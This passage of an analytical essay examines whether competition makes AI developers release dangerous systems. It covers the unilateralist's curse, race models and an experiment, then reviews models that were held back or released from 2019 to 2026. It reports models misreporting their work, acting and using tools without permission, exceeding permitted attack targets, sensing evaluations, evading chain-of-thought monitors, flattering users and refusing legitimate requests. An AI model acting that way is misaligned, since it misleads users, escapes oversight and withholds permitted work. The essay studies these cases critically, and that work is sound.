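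Suppose five developers can each release the same kind of dangerous system, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one releases it is about 41%. It would be 19% with two developers, 65% with ten and 88% with twenty. In general, the chance is 1 − (1 − e)ᴺ, where e is each developer's chance of error and N is the number of developers. Carlsmith expects N to grow as more companies and countries learn to build such systems, unless somebody actively prevents it.

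One of the paper's historical examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have released them, but Thomas Austin, a landowner, did so in 1859, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Austin didn't need anyone else's agreement, so his mistake was enough to cause the damage even if most landowners would have judged the risk correctly.

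The 41% figure assumes that the five judgments are independent, which is unlikely because developers read much of the same research and may use similar tests. If all five always reached the same verdict, with the same 10% error rate, the chance of a release would fall to 10%. If they shared a verdict half the time and judged independently the other half, it would be about 26%. Correlation makes a release less likely, but when a shared verdict is wrong, all five developers make the same mistake and none of them is left to point it out.

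Using AI models to evaluate other AI models may lead developers to make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. The study did not examine decisions about releasing AI, so this is only indirect evidence.

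In the basic model, people are as likely to overestimate an action's value as to underestimate it. In an earlier draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) note that if estimates tend to be biased towards optimism, even one person acting alone may go ahead with something very harmful. Developers who have spent billions of dollars on a model have an obvious reason to hope that it is safe.

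A developer could partly escape the unilateralist's curse by asking why nobody else has released such a system. Its decision matters only if all the others hold back, and if they do, they may have seen evidence that it missed. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* considers a case where 15 people separately decide whether to publish a risky paper, and each person's impression of whether it would do good is right 75% of the time. If everyone with a favorable impression publishes, a harmful paper gets out about 99% of the time. If they all correctly account for what it would mean that nobody else had published, each person with a favorable impression has only about a 15% chance of publishing. The essay's formulas then give a harmful paper about a 43% chance of getting out. A majority vote would wrongly approve it about 2% of the time.

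Reasoning well alone helps, but sharing judgments and accepting the group's decision helps much more. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they stopped recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium held, and they agreed on containment rules in 1975. AI developers would have to agree to a similar procedure, and a single company that refused to follow it could still release its system.

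*The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good* objects that people who defied the majority, such as Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis, have often done great good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that more conformity might not have improved history. The objection is a good reason not to tell everyone to conform, but it doesn't make a mistaken release less likely.

### Volkswagen and Boeing

*Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, an If Anyone Builds It page that accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives two examples to show that reckless companies can still be competent enough to build dangerous systems. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015. Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people, because of flaws in a flight control system that, according to the page, managers knew about and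 downplayed. Both companies were, and still are, giants of very competitive industries. Yudkowsky and Soares think both were under pressure to get high-performing products to market sooner and more cheaply than their rivals.

Both companies, however, were caught and lost a lot of money. Carlsmith cites an estimate of about $20 billion in direct costs to Boeing, plus tens of billions more in cancelled orders. *If Anyone Builds It* itself acknowledges massive settlements and damage to both brands. Some other manufacturers may have become more careful after seeing this. Two notorious cases also don't show how often companies cut corners, because we rarely hear about managers who prevented an accident by delaying a product.

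The cases still count against the claim that every company will hold back. Volkswagen cheated for about seven years, and Boeing faced penalties only after hundreds of people had died. Boeing is the more troubling example for anyone who trusts the market, because the victims were its customers' passengers. Airlines cared about this danger, and the industry had regulators, lawsuits and decades of safety engineering. Boeing's managers presumably didn't expect the planes to crash, which suggests that a company can know about a fault without recognizing how dangerous it is.

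### Which parts depend on extinction-level stakes

Hidden faults and harm to outsiders are problems at any scale. Testing can miss faults that delete files as well as faults that kill people, and Volkswagen's pollution harmed people who had never bought its cars. The unilateralist's curse also applies to small harms, but it matters less when somebody can undo them. If one of five developers releases a bad model and then withdraws it, the result may be a scandal and some compensation. But if the harm is irreversible, the other four developers' caution will not have prevented it.

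The argument that "someone else will do it anyway" works best for a disaster that can happen only once. If a rival's system is going to kill everyone, a second dangerous system doesn't change the outcome. But smaller harms add up. When two companies sell models that help criminals commit fraud, the second company's model will usually create some new victims, even if some of the criminals would otherwise have used the first company's.

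The risk of extinction gives executives a reason to be careful, because they could die too, but it also makes lawsuits and fines irrelevant. Their incentive to be careful may therefore be weakest for somewhat smaller disasters. If a system might kill a million people, the company could never pay the full damages, but its executives could reasonably expect to survive.

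## What models and experiments show about safety under competition

Rival developers deciding whether to release a system have to guess what the others will do. The inequality B > p(1 − q)L leaves this out because it treats q, the chance that somebody else causes the disaster anyway, as fixed. Game theory is the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices. Game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which nobody would gain by changing only their own, though the result can still be bad for everyone.

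### A race in which precautions slow the winner

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions put a team at a disadvantage. The risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

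A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival builds a safe AI, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is "enmity", meaning how much the team minds a rival's safe win. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with e = 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. Teams cut safety even though a team that causes a disaster gets nothing, like every other team.

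Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capability, and one leads by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, its rival can win only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ. The rival would then succeed with a probability just under s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). Undercutting therefore pays only if

s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

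The leader can therefore choose safety up to Δ/e, capped at 1, without giving its rival a reason to overtake. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula and explain it in words: at that point the second team's gain from winning no longer makes up for the extra risk. (This is the safest stable outcome. If the rival pointlessly cut its safety further, the leader would have to follow to stay ahead.)

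With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. The rival would have to cut its safety to 0.2 to overtake, for an expected payoff of 0.2, which is the same as its expected payoff from losing (0.4 × 0.5). If enmity is 1 and the lead is unchanged, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If enmity is 0.2 or less, the leader can be completely safe.

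The paper compares this public-information case with two others. In one, each team knows only its own capability; in the other, no team knows any capability, even its own. Each capability is a random number between 0 and µ, so a high µ means that skill matters more than risk-taking. When no capabilities are known, each of n teams wins with probability 1/n. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by 1/µ per unit of safety cut, and winning is worth se more than losing. The cut also adds risk in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. These effects balance when se/µ = 1/n, so each team chooses s = µ/(en), again capped at 1.

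The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | Five teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | Two teams, µ = 0.5, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 50% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, knowing about capabilities never makes teams safer than knowing nothing about them. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that knows its rival is close behind has a reason to cut safety. According to the paper's abstract, danger increases as teams know more, but the last column shows an exception, which is also noted in the main text. When skill matters little and enmity is low, teams that know everyone's capability are safer than teams that know only their own.

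When teams know either no team's capability or every team's, adding teams always raises the risk of disaster, up to certainty, unless all teams already take full precautions. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can lower the risk if skill matters enough, because only weak teams skimp on precautions and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. For example, with µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

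The model is more reassuring about extinction than these figures suggest. If the disaster is extinction, a team with enmity e = 1 would consider a competitor's success as bad as everyone dying, and few executives can feel that way. With two teams, public information and µ = 2, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.1 lowers the chance of disaster from 42% to 5%. Enmity might be higher between governments that fear military defeat, or between rivals who doubt that the other side's AI would serve anyone but its owner.

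### When regulation helps and when it harms

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with many rounds. In each round, a company plays SAFE or UNSAFE. SAFE has a cost and moves the company forward at speed 1, while UNSAFE avoids the cost and is faster. Companies share a benefit in every round, with more going to the faster one, and whoever finishes first wins a much larger prize. In the main examples, the speed of UNSAFE is 1.5, the cost is 1, the benefit is 4 and the prize is 10,000.

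A company that plays UNSAFE may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned, and the probability of this is proportional to how often it has played UNSAFE. Someone may also find out, in which case the company earns nothing for that round.

Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 players. Some were always safe, some were always unsafe, and some started safe and then copied their opponent's previous move. Players tended to imitate whoever earned more, so the model predicts which behavior would spread.

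In a short race, the final prize is so large that the income from each round hardly matters. Let v be the speed of unsafe development relative to safe development, and r the chance of a setback for a company that is always unsafe. Two unsafe companies finish v times as fast as two safe ones, but each keeps its winnings only with probability 1 − r. Both would therefore earn more per round, on average, if they were both safe when v(1 − r) < 1, or r > 1 − 1/v. If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, the threshold for r is 33%.

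Safe behavior spreads only at a much higher risk. A company that plays safe wins half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. If it plays unsafe, it wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, v times as fast, provided it avoids a setback, which has probability r. If the company thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, playing safe is better on average only if 3v(1 − r) < 1, or r > 1 − 1/(3v). At a speed of v = 1.5, the risk must exceed about 78%.

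Regulation helps between 33% and 78%, where companies end up developing AI unsafely even though they would all earn more by being safe. Above 78%, they are mostly safe without regulation. Below 33%, forcing them to be safe lowers their average earnings, because the extra speed is worth the risk.

Neither threshold depends on the chance that unsafe play is detected. In a short race, losing one round's income is trivial next to the prize, so a regulator would need penalties about as large as the prize. In a long race, each round's income matters more, so detection can deter unsafe play. Unsafe play becomes rare once either detection or a setback is likely enough. With a 60% setback risk, unsafe players took over short races, while safe players and copiers took over long ones. But in some long races, companies play safe even though they would earn more on average by taking risks, and there the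 paper favors encouraging risk.

That advice makes sense for commercial failures but not for catastrophes. Han and colleagues report similar results when a setback also hurts the other racers, but they measure welfare by the players' average earnings, which leaves out people outside the race. A company might reasonably accept a 30% chance of losing a project to finish sooner, but nobody should accept a 30% chance of killing everyone for the same reason.

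### How many companies should be in the race?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI brings "doom" but delays its arrival. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three authors work, the main assumptions are that unsafe AGI could be catastrophic and that firms believe being first is enormously valuable.

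In one model, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms leads them to put more of it into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous. When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, firms keep racing even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Five equal firms are racing for a prize worth 40 to the winner, with a 30% chance of a disaster in which each would lose 100. Each firm expects to gain 8 from the prize (one fifth of 40) and lose 30 from the disaster, for a net payoff of −22. A firm that drops out still faces the same risk of disaster if the others continue, so its expected payoff falls to −30. All five would prefer that nobody raced, but none gains by leaving. They therefore build the unsafe system even though they fully recognize the danger, which was LeCun's condition for not building one.

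In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer when there are fewer firms than the critical number, because firms spend some of the extra resources on safety, but more dangerous when there are more. Limiting access to computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in an industry with few firms. Dziuda told her school that governments might combine limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain.

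In the model, a single firm can also slow the race somewhat by convincing rivals that it has committed itself to slower, safer work, which should lead them to slow down too. A publicly funded project that puts safety first could have a similar effect. Bueno de Mesquita adds that companies may call for regulation out of self-interest, because common rules would reduce the pressure to match their rivals. These predictions rest on assumptions about incentives, and the paper says only that such policies can improve welfare "in some environments".

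Researchers disagree about whether extra competitors make developers more or less reckless. Polborn (2025) found that they make everyone less reckless. In that model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and the most reckless one determines how far all of them go. The 2026 paper, which Polborn co-wrote, started from different assumptions and found the opposite. A regulator deciding whether to block or encourage a merger would need to know which assumptions fit the industry.

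Models also disagree about whether a worse catastrophe makes companies more careful. It doesn't in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), because every player suffers the catastrophe no matter who deploys, so the loss cancels out of each player's decision about when to deploy. This resembles the earlier inequality when q is close to 1. By contrast, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. The firms can keep racing forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high.

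Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to keep to a slower pace. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, ignorance was safest because teams choose once and cannot respond to one another later, so learning about a close rival only gives them a reason to take risks. Firms trying to hold back over a long period, by contrast, need to see that the others are doing the same. Secrecy may therefore reduce the pressure to race while making restraint harder to maintain. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could even lead countries to a moratorium, but its two players also choose only once, between two policies.

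### An experiment with paid players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an online experiment based on the SAFE/UNSAFE game. The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 340 finished. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. Their average age was 28.5, and 44% were South African.

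Each participant played a company in a race against one other participant. In each round, players chose SAFE, which moved them forward one step, or UNSAFE, which moved them one and a half. They earned 1 unit each if both chose SAFE and 2 each if both chose UNSAFE. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth onward, which gives an average of nine rounds. Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

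Only a winner or tied player could suffer a setback, which wiped out all of that player's earnings from the race. Its probability was the share of UNSAFE moves multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. These rules give the following average earnings to players who never change their move:

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe |
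|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At the higher risk levels, two safe players do much better than two unsafe ones. But each player has a strong temptation to cut corners once, because a half-step lead is enough to win the whole prize. In a nine-round race against someone who is always safe, a single UNSAFE move raises expected earnings from 59 to about 99, even when the maximum risk is 90%.

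Participants chose UNSAFE 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in the 60% and 90% groups. Before collecting data, the researchers had predicted that people would choose UNSAFE less often at 90% than at 60%, but the difference was negligible (Cohen's d = −0.03, a gap of 3% of a standard deviation). People's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice among gambles, did not predict how they played, though the researchers had expected it to.

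The 10% group behaved less safely than each of the other groups, by about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.34 and 0.32), and both gaps were barely statistically significant. The researchers added the 10% group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group and 43% in the 90% group. Once the researchers accounted for participants' backgrounds, the gaps were no longer significant, so the result is weak evidence that a lower personal risk made people less careful.

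The rival's previous move was a better predictor of whether someone chose UNSAFE. In one of the main analyses, the odds of choosing UNSAFE were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had done so. At those odds, a 50% chance would become about 70%. The association was weaker in the statistical model planned before the experiment, where it narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057).

Fernández Domingos and Han report, including in their title, that participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often. The evidence is fragile. In their fullest analysis, when both players had just been safe, each step further behind raised the odds of choosing UNSAFE by about a third (p = 0.048). Without an adjustment for players' first moves, the effect was smaller and not significant (p = 0.113). In simpler analyses that didn't let the effect of position depend on recent moves, players who were ahead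 were slightly more likely to choose UNSAFE. The researchers had not planned to test the role of position or the rival's last move, and they say that these are associations, not proof of cause.

The experiment shows that ordinary people often cut corners when it helps them win, even at considerable risk to their own earnings. But a setback affected only the player who had it, and a player who lost the race faced no risk, so the experiment can't show what people would do if a mistake hurt everyone. Real executives also have colleagues, lawyers and regulators, and far more than £2 at stake.

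Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game in groups of two to five. The seven models tested did not share a strategy, and adding players had no consistent effect. Models that could state the rules sometimes lost track of the race or miscalculated their payoffs, and some changed their play when the researchers described the same game differently. Simulations of this kind are poor evidence about how companies would behave.

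### If safety doesn't cost speed, or second place pays

These models mostly build in a trade-off between safety and speed instead of testing whether it exists. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) asserts that developing AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also treats racing as being willing to give up some safety for an advantage. Rinehart disagrees, arguing in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (2026) that pressure to release new models has created powerful incentives to build better alignment tools.

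Both sides can be right about different kinds of safety work, since customers pay for some precautions and never notice others. If every precaution increased a team's score in Armstrong's model, all teams would choose complete safety and competition would do no harm. Suppose instead that precautions slow a team down only above a safety level of 0.7, because customers want the ones below it. Teams would then choose at least 0.7, but competition could still lead them to skip the rest, leaving up to a 30% chance of disaster.

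The assumption that the winner takes most matters just as much. Enmity (e) in Armstrong's model can also stand for the money a team loses by coming second. If the runner-up earns 90% of what the winner does, e is 0.1, and the leader can be completely safe with a lead of only 0.1. In Han's model, a smaller final prize makes a short race behave more like a long one, where steady income matters more and the risk of detection can deter unsafe development. The experiment provides little evidence about markets where the winner doesn't take most, because its prize was about 50 times what a player could earn in a typical round.

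Companies may even release AI too slowly if coming second is profitable enough. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that an advantage from going first can cause premature deployment, especially when companies' technologies are similar. But companies may also delay to learn from their rivals' experience, in which case too few enter the market. This supports the earlier point that latecomers can copy the leader and avoid its mistakes.

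The market for today's chatbots does not look like a race with one winner, since several companies sell competing models. A system that could do most research by itself might be different, because its owner could use it to get further ahead. *Against racing to AGI* argues that the benefits of winning may be overestimated and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. But developers act on the benefits they expect, even if they overestimate them. If they expect little from being first with a chatbot and a great deal from being first with superhuman AI, their restraint over ordinary products will be a poor guide to how they handle the most dangerous systems.

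Armstrong's teams also know exactly how likely their own system is to cause a disaster. Real developers have to estimate that risk, and the hidden faults and optimistic errors described earlier would add to the risk they knowingly accept. A company with a large lead and no enmity toward its rivals could choose what it believed was complete safety and still build a dangerous system.

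## Which systems developers have held back and which they have released, 2019 to 2026

Between 2019 and 2026, AI developers announced several times that they were holding back a finished or nearly finished model. Most of these holds ended within months or covered only part of what the model could do. The table lists the better-documented ones, along with two releases that went wrong and a model that Anthropic never meant to sell.

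| Model and date | Decision | Stated reason | Similar models already available | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI), February 2019 | Full version held back | People might mass-produce propaganda | A smaller GPT-2 | Full release after nine months |
| GPT-4o update (OpenAI), April 2025 | Released | Early users liked it | The previous GPT-4o | OpenAI withdrew it within days because it flattered users |
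| Grok update (xAI), July 2025 | Released | To make it less "politically correct" | Rival chatbots | Antisemitic posts; xAI took Grok offline and apologized |
| Open-weight model (OpenAI), July 2025 | Delayed | More safety tests | Open-weight models from Meta, DeepSeek and others | Release about three weeks later |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic), April 2026 | Selected users only | Skill at finding software flaws | Anthropic's Opus models | Public release of a version several months later |
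| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI), June 2026 | Selected customers first | A request from the Trump administration | Earlier OpenAI models | GPT-6 Astra succeeded it in September |
| Model 2 (Anthropic), August 2026 | No plan to release | Exploratory research model | Anthropic's Mythos 5 | Heavy use inside Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), August 2026 | Slowed, then released with limits on cyber functions | Possible "Critical" cyber capability | GPT-5.6; Anthropic's Fable and Mythos | Release 27 days after OpenAI announced the slowdown |
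| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI), September 2026 | Shelved | It misled users and exceeded its authorization | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra followed 50 days later |

In every case except GPT-5.6, the developer apparently made the decision itself. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, which sets out which capabilities require which safeguards, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for a new model. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The executives accountable for lost sales therefore also decide, under the committee's oversight, whether a model is safe enough to sell.

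OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to a preview for a small group of business partners because the Trump administration asked it to, according to AInauten's *OpenAI will delay GPT-5.6 after Trump administration request*. Government officials reportedly reviewed customers case by case, and OpenAI said this should not become the long-term default. AInauten is a news-summary site, so the details are uncertain. If they are right, this is evidence that a government can get a developer to limit a release by asking, but it is weak evidence of how careful developers are without such a request.

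### Models that people might misuse

OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model, in February 2019 but at first published only a small version. According to TheBlaze, a conservative American outlet, the company warned that people could use the model to mass-produce propaganda or misleading text. OpenAI then published larger versions in stages and released the full model in November 2019, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two graduate students at Brown University had released their own copy of the full-size model.

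The students' copy of GPT-2 shows how the no-substitute premise can fail even when the leading developer holds back. But the students could make it only because GPT-2 was small. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Very few organizations could repeat that, so a substitute for a frontier model is more likely to come from a rival company or from someone who steals the model's weights.

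GPT-2 proved much less dangerous than OpenAI had feared, but a careful developer ought to hold back some models that later prove harmless, because it has to decide before it knows whether they are dangerous. If holding back GPT-2 was a mistake, it did little harm, since the public waited nine months for a text generator that was soon obsolete. People who doubt later warnings often bring up GPT-2. TheBlaze, for example, cites it to help readers judge whether Anthropic's Claude is as dangerous as the company claims.

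OpenAI's next well-known delay was of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* reproduces Sam Altman's post of 12 July 2025, in which he said the company needed time "to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas." This was the model's second delay that summer, and OpenAI released it on 5 August.

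OpenAI had good reason to take extra care with this model because it could not withdraw the weights once people had downloaded them. Safety may not have been the only reason for the delay, though. Analytics Insight cites unnamed sources who said it was partly because the team wanted to include a recent research advance in the model. The release was delayed twice, and both reasons could easily have played a part.

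In April 2026, Anthropic said it would not release Claude Mythos to the public because the model was too good at finding dormant software bugs. Instead, it gave access to a group of organizations. According to TheBlaze, the group included Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Palo Alto Networks, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used free software. Anthropic released a version of the model to the public several months later, according to a BBC report carried by the Kenyan broadcaster KBC.

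The choice of users fits the stated reason, because companies that run or defend important software could use the model to find and repair flaws before criminals had a similar tool. Even a temporary hold like this can do a lot of good if the defenders work quickly and no rival releases an equivalent in the meantime. It would help much less against a danger that a few months of repairs could not remove.

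### GPT-6 Astra, a dangerous capability that OpenAI confirmed and then released

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it was slowing the release of its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

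By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did reach the Critical level, and two days later it released the model with stronger protections. It had slowed down four weeks earlier because it suspected Astra had reached that level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

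OpenAI's own policy allowed this. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company may still sell a model that reaches a dangerous level if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks. OpenAI could recognize that Astra's abilities were dangerous and still judge the product safe, because it was judging the model and its safeguards together. LeCun's "if you realize it's not safe" does not account for this. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability can release the model, give it up, or add protections until the developer itself decides they are sufficient.

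Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that, as one of the protections for Astra, only trusted testers would at first get its most powerful cyber capabilities. Two months later, on 5 November, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a separate product built around the kind of ability that had raised enough concern to slow a release in August. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists it as an advance in "aligned cybersecurity agents".

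OpenAI also had evidence that GPT-6 Astra behaved better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It built a test, based on the Hugging Face break-in, that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and the opportunity to go beyond the targets it has permission to attack. At launch, OpenAI said that Sol had gone beyond its permitted targets in 48% of cases when it ran without the public product's safeguards, while Astra had done so in none.

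A score of zero does not show that a model's true violation rate is zero. In a hypothetical test of 100 independent trials with no violations, a true rate of 3% would still be plausible, because a model with that rate would get through all 100 about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Over a million such tasks, that model would exceed its authority about 30,000 times. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way outside the test. OpenAI acknowledged part of this problem on 9 September, six days after the release, when it revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests. In the revision, OpenAI said that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. It told readers to consider the result alongside the remaining failures, the limits of monitoring, and signs that the model could tell when it was being evaluated.

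A week after OpenAI announced Astra's slowdown, Anthropic said that its own most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On the day OpenAI confirmed Astra's cyber capability, Anthropic introduced updated versions of its Fable and Mythos models. The updates were meant to address complaints about the earlier versions, including their cost and their tendency to refuse legitimate requests. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

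Customers also complain when safeguards get in their way, and a rival that loosens them may win business, which complicates Sacks's argument that the market rewards alignment. Some of this pressure is healthy, because a model that refuses harmless requests is a worse product and no safer. But developers have to decide which requests are dangerous while their customers press them to refuse less.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, held back for its own behavior

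OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September, Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the company had dropped the plan after its researchers raised concerns during testing. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that it had got worse in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

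This case is the best evidence for LeCun's prediction. OpenAI's own staff found the faults before release, managers took the finding seriously, and the company gave up a planned upgrade to its main product. In KBC's report, Tony Cohn of the Alan Turing Institute called the decision a welcome sign, though he also wanted government-approved regulators to verify safety. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, also gave OpenAI credit, but objected that a private company should not decide whether the public gets a potentially dangerous product. The objection is sound even if OpenAI decided correctly, because the company could have chosen to release the model anyway.

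The faults were also unusually easy to act on. Testers could see them, and customers would also notice and object to a model that misreports its own work. In Wei Dai's terms, they were legible problems. GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence that a developer will hold back a model with faults of this kind, but it does not show what a developer will do when a model hides its faults from testers, or when the faults hurt only outsiders.

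OpenAI also had little to lose by waiting, because it had released GPT-6 Astra 25 days earlier and could keep selling it. In the inequality B > p(1 − q)L, B was only the extra revenue from a somewhat better version, so even a modest expected loss was enough to justify the delay. B would be much larger for a developer with nothing comparable on sale, especially if a rival had just overtaken it.

Developers had held back earlier systems mostly because people might misuse them, but GPT-6.1 Astra's main problem was misalignment. A company can reduce the risk of criminal misuse by choosing its customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos. This helps much less when a model exceeds its instructions, because it may do so while working for trustworthy users, including the company's own engineers.

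Press accounts differed over how final the decision was. Beaumont called it a delay in the Associated Press article *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, while Zeff wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release and would work on the safety of future models. Both descriptions fit what followed, since OpenAI never released that version but did launch GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the launch came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, and that OpenAI claimed to have beaten Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work.

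*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's system card for the new model. According to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, a problem close to one of the reasons OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1. OpenAI also found it less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards) and adjusted which high-risk requests the model refuses. The model showed more signs of detecting when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

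These comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, so GPT-6.2 may still be much more honest than GPT-6.1, the version OpenAI withheld. OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet, and it published the regressions, for which thezvi gives it credit. Still, seven weeks after withholding a model partly for misreporting its work, OpenAI released one that was somewhat worse in a related way than the model already on sale. GPT-6.2 was also the first model OpenAI had released at the "High" level for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to help build better AI. So when OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1, it was not simply requiring a new model to be at least as safe as the old one in every respect.

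### Releases that failed in public

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it praise users excessively and endorse bad ideas, a fault known as sycophancy. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. It then admitted that some expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behavior was slightly off. The company had released the update anyway because its other tests looked fine and the people who tried it liked it.

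OpenAI's managers had good numbers and a vague unease about releasing the sycophantic model, and they went with the numbers. Most managers probably would have done the same, and nobody had to be reckless for it to happen. Early users may also enjoy sycophancy, so the usual commercial test of whether people like the product was misleading.

xAI's "MechaHitler" failure in July 2025 was cruder. After a system update and a push to make Grok "less politically correct", the chatbot posted antisemitic and other hateful messages. PhoneArena reports that xAI took Grok offline, deleted some of the posts, changed its instructions and apologized for "horrific behavior". The apology appeared on 12 July, the day Altman announced more safety tests for the open-weight model, so two frontier developers were showing very different standards of care at the same moment.

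PhoneArena also mentions Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, which told people to eat rocks and put glue on their food. All these products ran on the companies' own servers, so the companies could correct them after release. LeCun expects AI to become safe through this kind of correction, which more or less works for faults of this size.

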